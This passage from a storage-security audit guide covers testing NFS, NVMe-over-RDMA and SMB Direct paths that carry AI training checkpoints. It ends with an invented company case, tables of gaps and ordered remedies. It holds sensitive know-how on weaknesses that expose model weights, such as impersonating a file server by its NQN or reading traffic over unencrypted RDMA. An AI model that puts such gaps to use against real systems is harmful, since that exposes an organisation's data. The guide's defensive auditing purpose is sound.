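### Step 6: Repeat after a reconnect, a failover and an upgrade

**Reconnect.** The auditor disconnects and reconnects the client, then checks the transport and security settings again. For NFS with TLS, a stricter test is to turn off TLS on a test server while a client is connected, then break the connection. According to Lever, Linux should keep trying to reconnect with TLS. The client therefore passes if the mount stalls and fails if it continues to read files.

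**Failover.** Microsoft suggests starting a large copy over SMB Direct and then unplugging a cable or disabling a network card. This only checks that the copy continues. The auditor should also capture traffic on the path that takes over, because the traffic may have moved to TCP or to an address without an IPsec policy. If the store has a standby server, the auditor should repeat steps 2 to 5 on it.

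Saving the results of steps 2 and 3 makes it easy to see what an upgrade changed. Defaults are especially worth checking. For example, the Linux NFS client's TLS default depends on the kernel version, so it is safer to specify the required setting in the mount options.

### Results that look like a pass

**The protection is permitted but not required.** One of Red Hat's examples lets clients choose between krb5, krb5i and krb5p, so a client may pick a flavor that doesn't encrypt. A Linux NFS server with TLS turned on also accepts unencrypted clients unless the export's xprtsec option excludes them. The auditor should try to connect with the protection turned off and confirm that the server refuses.

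An NVMe volume might have a TCP connection encrypted with TLS but send data over an unencrypted RDMA connection. This can happen because a host can have several connections to one volume, a feature called multipathing that Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 turns on by default. `nvme list` can show such a volume as a single drive, so the auditor needs `nvme list-subsys`, which shows each connection separately.

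**All the hosts share one key.** Step 4 looks like a pass because machines without the key fail, but the hosts can still impersonate one another. A subsystem that serves 64 hosts should have 64 different keys. The auditor can compare hashes of the keys to keep the keys out of the audit records.

Kerberos traffic in a packet capture doesn't prove that Kerberos protects the checkpoints. A Linux client with Kerberos configured tries to use it for NFS version 4 leases, the records that keep file locks valid, and can do so even when the mount uses `sys` for file access.

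**Another export reaches the same data.** An export with the crossmnt option also gives access to any file systems mounted beneath it. Those without their own export entry get the parent's security options. An administrator might protect the checkpoint directory's export and overlook the parent's.

Exporting only part of a file system is also risky. *exports(5)* warns that a malicious client may be able to guess the internal identifiers of files outside the exported directory, or use one directory's weaker security options to reach files in another. The page recommends `no_subtree_check`, but this appears to be a mistake, because it also says that this option turns off the relevant check. Giving checkpoints their own file system, with a single export, is simpler.

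On Windows, too, if an administrator requires encryption on one share, another share of the same folder may still accept unencrypted connections. Requiring encryption for the whole server prevents this.

### An invented installation

Suppose several teams at a company train 70-billion-parameter models on 64 Linux machines. Only one job runs at a time, and it saves a checkpoint in the background every 30 minutes. A full checkpoint is 980 GB. The machines save to four file servers using NFS over RDMA, and the file servers store the data on two arrays using NVMe over RDMA. All these machines use the same RoCEv2 switches. A Linux copy machine sends finished checkpoints to a Windows Server 2022 archive using SMB Direct.

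Step 1 shows that the copy machine reads checkpoints through a second NFS export, a path that isn't in the network diagram. This export uses TCP and accepts sys from any machine on the network. The main export accepts both krb5p and sys, and all 64 training machines use sys.

In step 4, the test machine opens a spare volume on an array by giving a file server's NQN. In step 5, the test phrase is readable on all four paths, including the one to the archive, which requires encryption. The copy machine's old kernel has the fault that Metzmacher fixed, so it encrypts the SMB messages but not the file data it sends by RDMA.

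| Path | Host authentication | User authentication | Integrity | Confidentiality | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File servers to arrays, NVMe over RDMA | No | Doesn't apply | No | No | Any machine on the switches can pose as a file server |
| Training machines to file servers, NFS over RDMA | No | No | No | No | Root on one machine can reach every team's checkpoints |
| Copy machine to file servers, NFS over TCP | No | No | No | No | The second export bypasses controls on the main one |
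| Copy machine to archive, SMB Direct | Archive only | Yes | SMB messages only | SMB messages only | The weights are readable in transit |

For the training machines, the company has to decide whether krb5p is fast enough. Without encryption, a save takes 40 seconds. If each file server can decrypt 3.6 GB/s, the rate in the *RoCE BALBOA* test, a save would take:

980 GB ÷ (4 × 3.6 GB/s) ≈ 68 seconds

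Even if Kerberos's slower ciphers halve that rate, a save takes about 2.3 minutes. That fits within the 30 minutes between saves, so the company chooses krb5p and doesn't need to buy new network cards for this path. A restart would take up to about 100 seconds longer, which the company accepts.

The NVMe path is harder to fix. The file servers run Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10, which supports NVMe authentication only over TCP, according to Red Hat's *Configuring NVMe host authentication*. Switching to TCP with TLS would also encrypt the data, but it could be slow on some arrays, such as those running NetApp's ONTAP, which doesn't support hardware offload for TLS. The company instead keeps RDMA, isolates the arrays and plans to encrypt the volumes on the file servers.

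| Order | Remedy | What it fixes | Test for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use the switches to let only the file servers reach the arrays | Access to the arrays from other machines | Test machine can't reach the arrays |
| 2 | Remove the second export and move the copy machine to the main one with krb5p | The unlisted path | Old export no longer mounts, and the phrase is unreadable |
| 3 | Update the copy machine's kernel and use encrypted SMB over TCP | Readable weights on the way to the archive | Phrase is unreadable |
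| 4 | Move all 64 training machines to krb5p, then remove sys from the main export | Impersonation of users, and readable or altered traffic | Mount with sys fails, and the phrase is unreadable |
| 5 | Sign each checkpoint's manifest and keep a trusted version record | Undetected changes or rollbacks, on any path | An altered dummy checkpoint and an old one both fail to load |
| 6 | Encrypt the volumes on the file servers | Readable weights on the way to the arrays | Phrase is unreadable |

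The first three remedies come first because they are quick and don't affect training jobs. The fourth closes the largest gap but takes longer, since every team needs its own account and a safe way to renew tickets during long runs. The main export will fail the audit until sys is removed, but removing it too early would leave machines that haven't switched yet unable to save checkpoints.

The company lets its current training runs continue but stops copying checkpoints to the archive until the third remedy passes. It also waits until the fourth passes to start a run whose weights must stay secret. That run can start before the volumes are encrypted only if the company trusts its switches, because until then only isolation protects the weights between the file servers and the arrays.

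After the fourth remedy, the mount with sys fails as it should. The auditor then switches to a standby file server and tries again. This time the mount succeeds, because nobody had updated the exports there. The company corrects the standby's exports and repeats the failover test before starting the secret run.
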